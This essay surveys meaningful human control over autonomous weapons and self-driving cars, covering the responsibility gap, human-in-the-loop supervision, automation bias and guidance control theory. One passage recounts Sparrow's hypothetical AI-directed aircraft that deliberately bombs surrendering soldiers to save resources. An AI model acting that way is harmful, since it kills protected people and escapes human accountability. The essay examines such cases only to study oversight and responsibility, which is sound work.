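# Meaningful human control as a property of whole systems, and its compatibility with high automation

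## Autonomous machines and the demand for human control

Meaningful human control is the control that people must keep over an autonomous machine if its risks are to stay acceptable and someone is to remain responsible for what it does. Campaigners brought the phrase into use in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons, and writers on self-driving cars and other automated systems have since adopted it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave what they took to be the first full philosophical account of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that high autonomy in a machine can and should go together with human control. This sounds odd at first because a machine is ordinarily considered autonomous to the extent that nobody controls it.

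### Autonomy, loops and levels

Engineers call a system "autonomous" if it works from sensor data in open and changing surroundings without direct human control or supervision. Article 36, a British campaign group that scrutinises weapons, uses the example of the self-driving car in its 2013 briefing for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define autonomous weapons more narrowly, as robot weapons that, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Neither definition requires a machine with a will of its own. A person still enters the car's destination or launches the weapon, but does not directly control the steps that follow.

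Most people probably take "human control" to mean direct control, in which a person steers, approves or can stop each action close to the moment it happens. Military writers describe that person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in, for example, a missile launch. A person in the loop must act or approve each time. The British Reaper drone worked this way in 2012, using its weapons only on a command from the flight crew, according to a government statement reproduced in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). A person on the loop supervises and can intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) describes air and missile defences with automatic modes, which people supervise and which stop many simultaneous threats from overwhelming a ship or a base.

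A person out of the loop takes no part during operation. Article 36 gives the example of a sensor-fused shell. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch. The shell's sensors then look for a signal such as the engine heat of a combat vehicle, and the shell strikes the first object that matches, which might be a tractor or a school bus. The commander is out of the loop in this sense but still had a say, having chosen the place and the moment.

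SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades the automation of road vehicles from 0 to 5 by how driving is divided between the person and the machine.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives; the car may warn or briefly intervene | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The car handles either steering or speed, the person does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
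| 2 | The car handles both steering and speed; the driver must supervise constantly | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | The car drives in limited conditions; the person must take over on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in slow motorway traffic |
| 4 | The car drives within set limits and needs nobody to take over | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | The car drives wherever a person could | A hypothetical car with no such limits |

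A driver at level 2 is on the loop, and a passenger in a level 4 taxi is out of the loop. The levels describe how much of the driving the machine does. They don't measure how safe the car is or determine who is responsible for a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 after his car's software classified a large white truck as part of the sky. The car was a Tesla running Autopilot, so its driver still counted as supervising under the scale.

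Both vocabularies are mainly about the person nearest to the machine. But a driverless taxi also depends on the engineers who trained its software, the streets its operator has mapped, the staff who help when it gets stuck and the authority that licensed it. A socio-technical system is a machine together with its users, designers, physical surroundings, rules and institutions, taken as one unit. The loop vocabulary does not cover whether control belongs to that unit or to the person at the controls.

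### The responsibility gap

One reason to want human control is that somebody should answer for harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines put this in doubt. He started from the ordinary rule that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action (a condition of knowledge) and can freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts (a condition of control).

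The rule is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results when she switches it on. If the machine does not behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. The same holds for things simple enough to need no manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

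Matthias then compares two versions of an accident on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents that are no one's fault. In the second, the vehicle learns to steer around difficult ground by storing images of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there, and the programmer can argue that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose its route based on data it gathered after landing.

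Learning undermines both conditions, knowledge and control. A neural network contains no list of rules for its maker to read, so she can find out what it has learned only by testing it, and her tests go out of date if it keeps learning in use. Her control suffers because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and she cannot remove them without also stopping the learning. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

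Matthias argues that having a person supervise the machine is not always a workable remedy. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. He points out that if every such machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. In other cases, the machine works too fast or handles too many variables for a person to supervise it, as with a controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, a problem called the responsibility gap. He thinks it unrealistic for society to close the gap by giving up such machines.

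The argument is at its strongest about single outcomes and seems weaker about the decision to put a machine to work in the first place. Matthias half concedes as much. A lift manufacturer that failed to advertise the dangers of its product might, he allows, be responsible for selling it. But he brushes aside the reply that the maker at least knows the failure rate, on the ground that a statistic is no guarantee against error. So the size of the gap depends on what a person has to know and control, the particular act or the range of things the machine may do, and Matthias asks for the particular act. (Later writers distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap; his is chiefly about blame.)

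*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war and draws a harsher conclusion. Sparrow holds that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can answer for the deaths in it, since killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. In his test case, an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

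Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned their customers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices they did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once the weapon really picks its own targets, since the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it. Punishment requires suffering that others could take seriously, and he sees no prospect of that in any foreseeable weapon. He compares such machines with child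 soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to bear responsibility themselves. He argues that deploying such machines is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He thinks the guided weapons of his day, including missiles that find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. His argument applies to machines that act on reasons of their own, and he admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" do otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. Matthias's argument requires only that the machine learns. Sparrow also grants that requiring human approval for every decision to use lethal force would avoid the problem for a time, though he expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links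 to push armies to abandon it.

### A phrase for the weapons debate

In 2013 the demand for human control became a slogan and then a diplomatic formula. That March, a British minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as a small technical step, and as entirely legal if the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war. In April 2013 Article 36, a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a paper on the contradiction. Its main objection was that the minister's promise excluded too little. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so there will always be some human control in a minimal sense.

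The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and gave three requirements. The operator and those who plan an attack need adequate information about the target, the context and the weapon's effects; a human operator must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In its briefing that November, Article 36 added the example that later writers repeat most often, of a person who is in the loop but has no meaningful control, because they press a fire button every time a light comes on and have no other information.

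*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" but notes that "human control" was already in use. By the time Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven surveyed the debate, the principle had become a reply to three ethical objections to autonomous weapons. The first was that robots of the near future would be unable to make the distinctions that the law of armed conflict requires, such as that between combatants and civilians, or between proportionate and excessive force. The second, held by the Holy See among others, was that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however good the machine. The third was the responsibility gap.

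One kind of control may not answer all three worries. The worry about distinctions concerns performance, so better sensors or a narrower area of use might meet it without anyone approving each shot. No improvement in performance would answer the objection in principle that machines must not decide over life and death. Nor would fixing in advance who answers for what, though an army could deal with at least part of the responsibility problem that way. The list of worries also varies. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American defence analysts writing for Just Security, found advocates of the principle concerned about an accountability gap, soldiers off-loading moral responsibility for killing, and weapons running out of control on the battlefield. Accordingly, the components of control that Horowitz and Scharre (2015) propose in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* include the design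 and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators, none of which appears among Article 36's three requirements of 2013.

States could accept the demand for meaningful human control because the phrase left so much open. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under such control, and Croatia said that a ban on weapons without it should not be unthinkable. When parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed the subject in Geneva in 2014, many welcomed the idea as a basis for talks, which have yet to produce a treaty. UNIDIR shows that supporters might still disagree widely about what control requires. For some, an operator must monitor the system and make every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target. For others, sound design and reliable functioning are enough, with no one in the loop for each attack. Many speakers also dropped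 Article 36's qualifier "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what people were supposed to control. Whether a human must decide on each attack is still in dispute. The United States kept to a different wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, blames such differences over terms for a stalemate about how to put the idea into practice.

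Article 36 (2016) treats human control as part of a larger system that includes the people who produce and maintain the technology. It also accepts that "meaningful" is vague, explaining that the word mainly marks a threshold that states have yet to define, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. UNIDIR adds that humanitarian law already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". This is a fair defence of the phrase as a negotiating tool, because courts and diplomats can give an open term its content over time. But an engineer has to settle what a weapon will treat as a target before anyone fires it, and a word whose meaning is still under negotiation does not help with that.

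Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found that proposals for meaningful human control contradicted one another. One author thought that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and means could preserve such control, while others insisted that an operator decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Both sides could appeal to the principle of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that without a theory of what this control consists in, it is hard to judge between such proposals, and lawmakers and designers cannot derive the rules or design requirements they need from the principle.

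## Why being in the loop is neither enough nor always necessary

The definition of direct control covers what a person can do to an action (steer, approve or stop it) and when (close to the moment it happens). It doesn't cover what the person knows, how long they have to think or whether they are paying attention. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, criticizes the loop vocabulary for the same reason: it counts operators as in the loop even when they aren't paying attention. DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop talking about loops and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting.

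Critics of direct control argue that it is not sufficient for meaningful human control, because a person may steer, approve or be able to stop an action even though the risks remain unacceptable or nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result. They separately argue that it is not necessary, because people can have meaningful control over an action that nobody steered, approved or could have stopped at the time.

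Someone can accept that having a human in the loop is not enough and still believe it is always necessary. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, took roughly this position in 2014. It demanded that a commander be present and also have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack quickly. Evidence that people supervise machines badly is relevant only to the first claim. Someone convinced by it could just as well conclude that nobody should build the machine.

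### What a person in the loop can lack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why being in the loop is not enough. One is that a person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more morally. DiNapoli describes an accident that fits this well. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The crew were steering the ship themselves, using a touch-screen system in a mode that let other stations on the ship take over the steering unilaterally. Control passed by accident from the helm to another station, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the tanker's path.

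The Navy's first report blamed complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty, while the people who developed and introduced the system faced no known consequences, according to press reporting that DiNapoli cites. He describes this pattern with the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which likens the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The McCain was not an autonomous ship, and steering is the most direct form of control, yet the crew had no say in a design choice that contributed heavily to the accident.

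Being in the loop is also not enough because the person may lack information or options. Article 36 gives the example of an operator who presses a fire button by reflex every time a light comes on. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar case, which they credit to the philosopher Peter Asaro, and note that a human has still fired the weapon each time.

People can depend on machines for their information and still be in control. Horowitz and Scharre compare the button-presser with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, and everything she knows about the target's position comes from sensors and computers. They still count her as being in control, because she combines the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon, the likely targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful. The button-presser could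 also refuse, but would have no grounds for deciding when to do so.

Some real systems lie between these two cases. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target shortly before the gun fires hundreds of rounds at it. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli described the human's part as pressing a button to authorise firing, within a time close to the limits of human reaction. The short window may matter less here, since there is seldom much to deliberate about when a mortar shell is falling on a base, but it would be much more troubling if the gun were aimed at people.

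The remaining reason concerns capacity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can make a real and intentional contribution to an outcome and still be psychologically unable to respond well, or misunderstand what the machine can do. A working stop button does not help someone who cannot recognise in time that they should press it. Some forms of legal liability require little more than causing the harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If an army names an operator as the responsible person without ensuring that these conditions are met, blaming the operator may be unfair, and a court may refuse to convict. Putting someone in the loop therefore does not by itself close the responsibility gap.

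### How well people supervise machines

Whether operators can supervise is partly a question for psychology. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers see the human operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator's job away. They then leave the operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

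Bainbridge gives four reasons why people do this remaining job badly:

- Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, a figure she takes from vigilance studies going back to 1950. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
- Skills fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, and has to take over at a moment when something is wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.
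- Operators who ran a process by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A monitor who must suddenly act has no time to build up that picture.
- The computer is there because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. So the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

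Bainbridge sums this up as the paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could do. The difficulty is therefore worse for people who approve or stop actions than for people who steer. The driver of a level 2 car, such as the one who died in the 2016 Tesla crash, has the job of monitoring. Bainbridge's paper is a short analysis with no experiment, and much of it concerns control rooms of the early 1980s. But it explains why adding a supervisor to a reliable machine may achieve little, because the supervisor gets almost no practice.

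Recent experiments mostly study a different kind of supervision, in which a person decides whether to accept an AI system's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system did not flag, a distinction that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from human factors research. Accepting a wrong suggestion does not prove bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, therefore describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

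The largest of these experiments randomised 2,784 participants who were checking an AI system's annotations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct the system's errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, describes the tendency to underreport errors to save work as weak. Attitudes seem to have mattered more. The half of the surveyed annotators who liked AI least corrected more of its output. They sometimes changed annotations that were already right, but were still more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. The accuracy of the system's first three suggestions made no difference to how people treated the next seven.

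*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares how well people did alone with how well they did after seeing the model's two leading answers. The analysis covers 122 low-confidence test items, where a combined system would most need human judgement, and separates those the model got right from those it got wrong.

| Items | Number of items | Change in human accuracy | p-value |
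|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 46 | +17.4 percentage points | 0.006 |
| The AI was wrong | 76 | +5.3 percentage points | 0.213 |

The second change is small enough to be due to chance. So the suggestions helped people recognise correct answers but did not clearly help them catch mistakes, which is a supervisor's job. The suggestions also did not measurably lower accuracy where the AI was wrong, although people who saw the model's output adopted its incorrect answers more than half the time.

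The evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them questions in which they had no stake, such as whether an offender would reoffend. Among studies in which experts did tasks from their own work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites conflicting results on time pressure, with hurried people relying on the machine more in some studies and less in others.

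This mixed record shows that direct control is not sufficient, because a person can be present and still supervise badly. It does not show that supervision is worthless, and judging written suggestions is quite unlike watching a road for an hour. The record does suggest that good supervision depends heavily on how the task is arranged, which people other than the supervisor usually decide. People rely less on wrong advice if they must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, though *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that they trust and prefer designs without this requirement. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

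### Control without steering

The second claim, that direct control is not necessary, rests on the philosophy of action. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. They begin with how people control their own bodies. A beginner at tennis has to watch the racket, but a good player leaves that part of the task to processes outside conscious attention and has more control over the shot as a result. People rely on the same kind of processes when they walk or type their PINs.

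Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio explain this by distinguishing control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity. A guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while robbers come in from underneath is controlling without having control. Someone can also have control without controlling. In their example, a university department's corridor lights switch on automatically. Nobody operates the lights, but the department's members control them as long as they decided in a meeting to install the system and could reverse that decision in another. If the university's administrators had imposed the same lights, the members would have no control over them, even if they liked them. The automatic system may even increase the department's control over its energy use, because it makes up for people who forget to flip a switch.

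Other writers use similar everyday cases. Wood (2026), who defends the use of weapons that operate without supervision, considers an office thermostat set to 72°F (about 22°C). It turns the heating up and down without his approval, and he still controls the temperature. He then imagines a more autonomous thermostat that senses how warm he feels, learns from experience and acts in ways he cannot readily follow. He thinks he would still be in control even if he could change the setting only early in the morning. Horowitz and Scharre use older examples against ICRAC's demand for a means of calling off an attack. A thrown rock cannot be recalled, and armies have fired without a complete view of the target area since at least the catapult. The same is true of "fire and forget" missiles. In their view, trained operators have effective control over them because they understand how the missiles will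 behave and what their limits are.

These cases establish that people can control things they are not steering. It's less clear how far this extends, because lights, thermostats and rocks can do very little. A thermostat can only make the room warmer or cooler, so whoever sets it has settled nearly everything in advance. A machine that moves through a city can produce many more outcomes, and if it learns, the person who switches it on may not know what they all are, which is the situation that worried Matthias.

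Reversibility also matters, since a department that dislikes its lights can change them at its next meeting, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that a shut-down button is sometimes necessary. A political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones might be responsible for what they do, but could no longer claim to control them if nobody could switch them off. They also say that direct control is preferable when the routines guiding an action may conflict with a person's wider goals, or when an outsider may take over the action and turn it against that person's interests. Software with a badly chosen objective seems to be an example of the first situation, and a hacked drone of the second.

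The critics of direct control do not fully agree on whether a stop button is necessary. Horowitz and Scharre think a missile can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can recall it, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think a drone that nobody can shut down is not. They may differ because of how long each weapon operates. A missile flies for a short time towards a target that someone has chosen, whereas a fleet of drones might go on selecting targets long after the circumstances in which the leader approved it have changed. If so, a way to intervene becomes more necessary the longer a machine acts on an old decision and the more harm it could do before anyone revises that decision.

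### The case for keeping a person there

The best argument for keeping a human in the loop is that designers cannot foresee everything. Bainbridge herself says that written procedures can't cover all the possibilities, so plants depend on operators to fill the gaps. Engineers tend to treat the variability of human behaviour as a defect, but *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls it "an indispensable asset", without which few of the usual remedies in human factors would work. Three legal scholars whom DiNapoli cites, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, list nine roles that humans play in automated decisions. Several support the argument, such as correcting errors, stopping a system in an emergency and slowing it down when it is moving too fast. If a learning machine can surprise its makers, as Matthias argued, someone on the spot may be the first to notice.

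A second advantage of requiring a human in the loop is that the human's presence is easy to verify. An inspector can see whether an operator is at the console without needing a theory of control. A 2024 White House framework used the idea this way when it prohibited federal agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons.

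The case against direct control allows that people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, so the argument about unforeseen events survives most of the criticism. But people's chances of catching a mistake depend on time and preparation. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds call for a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, she recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. A company that automates to save on staff has little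 reason to make that investment.

Ease of verification is a weaker argument than it looks. An inspector who finds a person at the console has established only that the person is there, which can mean very little, as in the reflex button example. It is also uncertain where the loop is. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The same driver in the same car is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping the distance.

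Still, a regulator might reasonably prefer a crude rule that inspectors can check to a better one that they can't. Critics of requiring a human in the loop therefore need to offer something else to inspect, such as how often operators practise, how long they have to decide and how many planted errors they catch. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

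## Control as a property of machine, surroundings and institutions together

If people can control machines they do not steer, that control must depend on something other than steering. Santoni de Sio (2016), in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, a white paper for the Dutch road authority, looked for it in the design of everything around the machine. He argued that handing tasks to a machine can preserve meaningful human control when the vehicle, the technical infrastructure and the social and legal institutions, taken as a whole, respond properly to the relevant moral and legal reasons of the people who design and use them.

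### What people control, and whose reasons count

On this definition, the thing under control is a whole socio-technical system, including its people. The driver of a partly automated car has reasons that the system should respond to, but she is also a component that can fail. Santoni de Sio gives the example of a driver who tends to switch on the "autopilot" where this is not recommended. Even if the engineers divided the work between car and driver sensibly, the system may be out of meaningful human control because the driver isn't motivated to do her share.

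In this debate, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, such as the presence of a child near the road. Not everything a person wants is a relevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car must always obey the public authority's traffic rules and sometimes follow the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's own unusual interpretation of them. Ignoring its owner's opinion that speed limits are only advice would not by itself put a car outside meaningful human control.

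The white paper's definition mentions the reasons of designers and users. Two years later, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required only that the reasons belong to human beings, and they added programmers, legislators and policy-makers to the people whose reasons could count. A system may therefore sometimes disregard its operator and still be under meaningful human control, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of someone else involved. They dropped the word "legal" from the definition, though they still treated traffic law as binding on cars. They also required the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so a manufacturer's assurance is not enough.

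Responsibility also changed from a purpose of control to part of the test for it. In 2016, Santoni de Sio wanted control to ensure that some person was liable whenever a car did something potentially criminal. The 2018 account separately requires at least one person to understand the system and know that others may hold them to account for its effects.

Santoni de Sio (2024), in *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, treats control as one part of freedom. He warns that AI may reduce people's ability to stay in control of their own decisions, a risk he discusses alongside employers' domination of workers and the power of governments and technology companies to steer political debate. His remedy is still better design, but his concern has moved from what a system responds to towards how it affects the people around it. A program that recommends news might respond well to the reasons of its makers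 and users and still leave the users less able to make up their own minds.

Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, find two ideals in the concept of meaningful human control (*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, 2024). The moral ideal is that individuals should keep control and responsibility within complex technical systems. The political ideal is that society should keep some control over where technology is going. For example, a driver's ability to brake serves the moral ideal, and a city's say over which streets automated cars may use serves the political one.

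It is less clear how people who neither make nor use the machine fit in, such as a cyclist being overtaken by an automated car. At one point in the white paper, Santoni de Sio includes the reasons of people who interact with automated vehicles. In the 2018 account, the cyclist's interests seem to count mainly through traffic law and road conventions, which protect her only as far as lawmakers and other road users have considered her.

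### Guidance control

The idea of responding to reasons comes from a theory about ordinary human action. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present the theory, guidance control requires that the mechanism that led to the action be moderately responsive to reasons and be the person's own. The mechanism is the process by which she came to act, such as deliberation, habit or a phobia.

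A mechanism is responsive to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons for acting differently and to act on them. Recognition alone is not enough. Suppose an agoraphobic could help someone in the street without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to go, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult for him to leave the house. His failure to help comes from his own mind but is not fully under his control. Powerful drugs, some brain injuries and addiction can excuse people for similar reasons.

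The test describes a disposition of the process that actually operated, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops, so it does not require that the person could have brought about the other circumstances. The idea is attractive for engineering because people can test a machine's dispositions by changing its inputs and watching what it does.

The ownership requirement is there because of manipulation. Someone who has been brainwashed may weigh reasons fluently and be able to act differently if the reasons change, but she has grounds for not regarding this way of deciding as her own. Fischer and Ravizza say that a person makes a mechanism, or way of deciding, her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and she must base both beliefs appropriately on her evidence. A person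 who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement, because she knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it for the outcome.

### From minds to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to autonomous machines. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if she has guidance control over it.
2. The mechanism behind an action can include artefacts and other people as well as the person's own brain.
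3. So when people act through an autonomous machine, the conditions of guidance control apply to the whole mechanism, including the machine.

They state the conclusion cautiously, as a basis on which to build an account of control.

The link between responsibility and guidance control is a compatibilist idea. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes in their genes, brains and upbringing. Incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians among them think that humans have a special power to escape such causes, while sceptics think that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no general position on which compatibilist theory is right, but they consider compatibilism the best foundation for their account. A compatibilist can accept that responsibility can remain when a person delegates a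 decision to something without the special power.

The argument probably depends less on compatibilism than this suggests. A libertarian can say that an engineer or a commander freely chose to use the machine and is responsible for that choice. She can also accept guidance control as one requirement of responsibility and add free will as another. The argument is harder to defend to sceptics about responsibility, who think no design can make anyone responsible. But they may still want machines that respond to human reasons, since such machines may do less harm.

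A more serious limit is that guidance control concerns only responsibility, whereas meaningful human control should also keep risks acceptable. A driver who races through a village for fun may have full guidance control over her driving, which is why others can blame her. A system that meets the argument's conditions may therefore still be unsafe.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven bring machines into the mechanism by appealing to a view in the philosophy of mind, associated with Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that the mind extends beyond the brain. On this view, a diary could be part of how its owner remembers her appointments. The white paper used a related idea of Clark's, "ecological control", in which a person directs an activity at the top level and leaves the details to unconscious processes or to tools.

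Philosophers dispute the extended mind, and even someone who accepts that a diary can be part of its owner's mind may deny that an automated car is part of anyone's. A diary has one owner, who consults it often and can check what it contains. An automated car involves many people, and its behaviour from minute to minute depends on facts that none of them knows.

The argument may not need the extended mind. People constantly act through things outside their minds, and others hold them responsible for it. Someone who tosses a coin is responsible for the outcome, even though nobody would call the coin part of her mind. But a coin does not respond to reasons, so if she has guidance control, the responsiveness must lie in her decision to use a coin, which she would presumably not have made with a life at stake. By the same reasoning, a commander might have guidance control over an attack by a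 weapon that cannot respond to anything, provided he chose the place and moment carefully enough. An account of whole systems can allow for this, because the commander and the weapon may respond to reasons together. But then guidance control does not settle how much of the responsiveness has to be in the machine.

The conclusion also extends the theory beyond individuals, who were Fischer and Ravizza's main concern. In an individual, the person whose mechanism responds to reasons is also the person who owns it. In a socio-technical system, these may be different people. An automated car might respond faithfully to traffic laws made by a parliament, while the only person who understands the car and accepts responsibility for it is an engineer who had no part in making those laws. Both of the 2018 conditions could then hold even though nobody has guidance control in the original sense.

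Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that nobody understands and endorses to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons but not to her own. The comparison doesn't apply to the engineer if she agrees with the laws, just as a driver can endorse the purpose of a speed limit. It is less clear whether it applies if she implements them only because it is her job. Their condition, as formally stated, requires understanding and doesn't mention endorsement, although the surrounding discussion mentions both.

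### One vehicle at three levels of design

Because the whole system has to respond to reasons, people can improve their control without changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish between designing the machine, its environment, and social and institutional practices. They give the example of a vehicle that cannot interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists.

The direct solution is to improve the vehicle until it recognises a cyclist, leaves her enough room and interprets her hand signals correctly. This is difficult because road users communicate largely without words. Santoni de Sio cites the researcher Mary Cummings, who told a US Senate hearing in 2016 that the autonomous vehicles of the time could not follow a police officer's directions. He suggests that vehicles could also send signals, such as flashing lights to show a pedestrian that the car will wait. He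 considers it irresponsible to teach cars about cyclists by letting them drive among cyclists when nobody has yet proven the technology safe, just as it would be to release a medicine and learn from the mistakes.

A city could instead redesign the environment by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. The white paper mentions small driverless "pods" in the Netherlands that ran at low speed on special tracks while a person monitored them. A separate lane doesn't make a vehicle any better at dealing with cyclists, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the vehicle may be under meaningful human control there, because it no longer encounters the situations it cannot handle.

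Giving the vehicle a lane separate from cyclists is the clearest case of control as a property of a whole system. One possible objection is that this confuses avoiding a situation with responding to a reason. Responsiveness depends on what would happen if a cyclist were in the lane, and the vehicle would still hit her. Whether the objection holds depends on how the lane is separated. A wall stops a cyclist who tries to enter, so the road and the vehicle together do respond to her. A painted line relies on her to stay away, and nothing in the system responds if she crosses it. Lanes also end at junctions, where the vehicle's weakness matters again.

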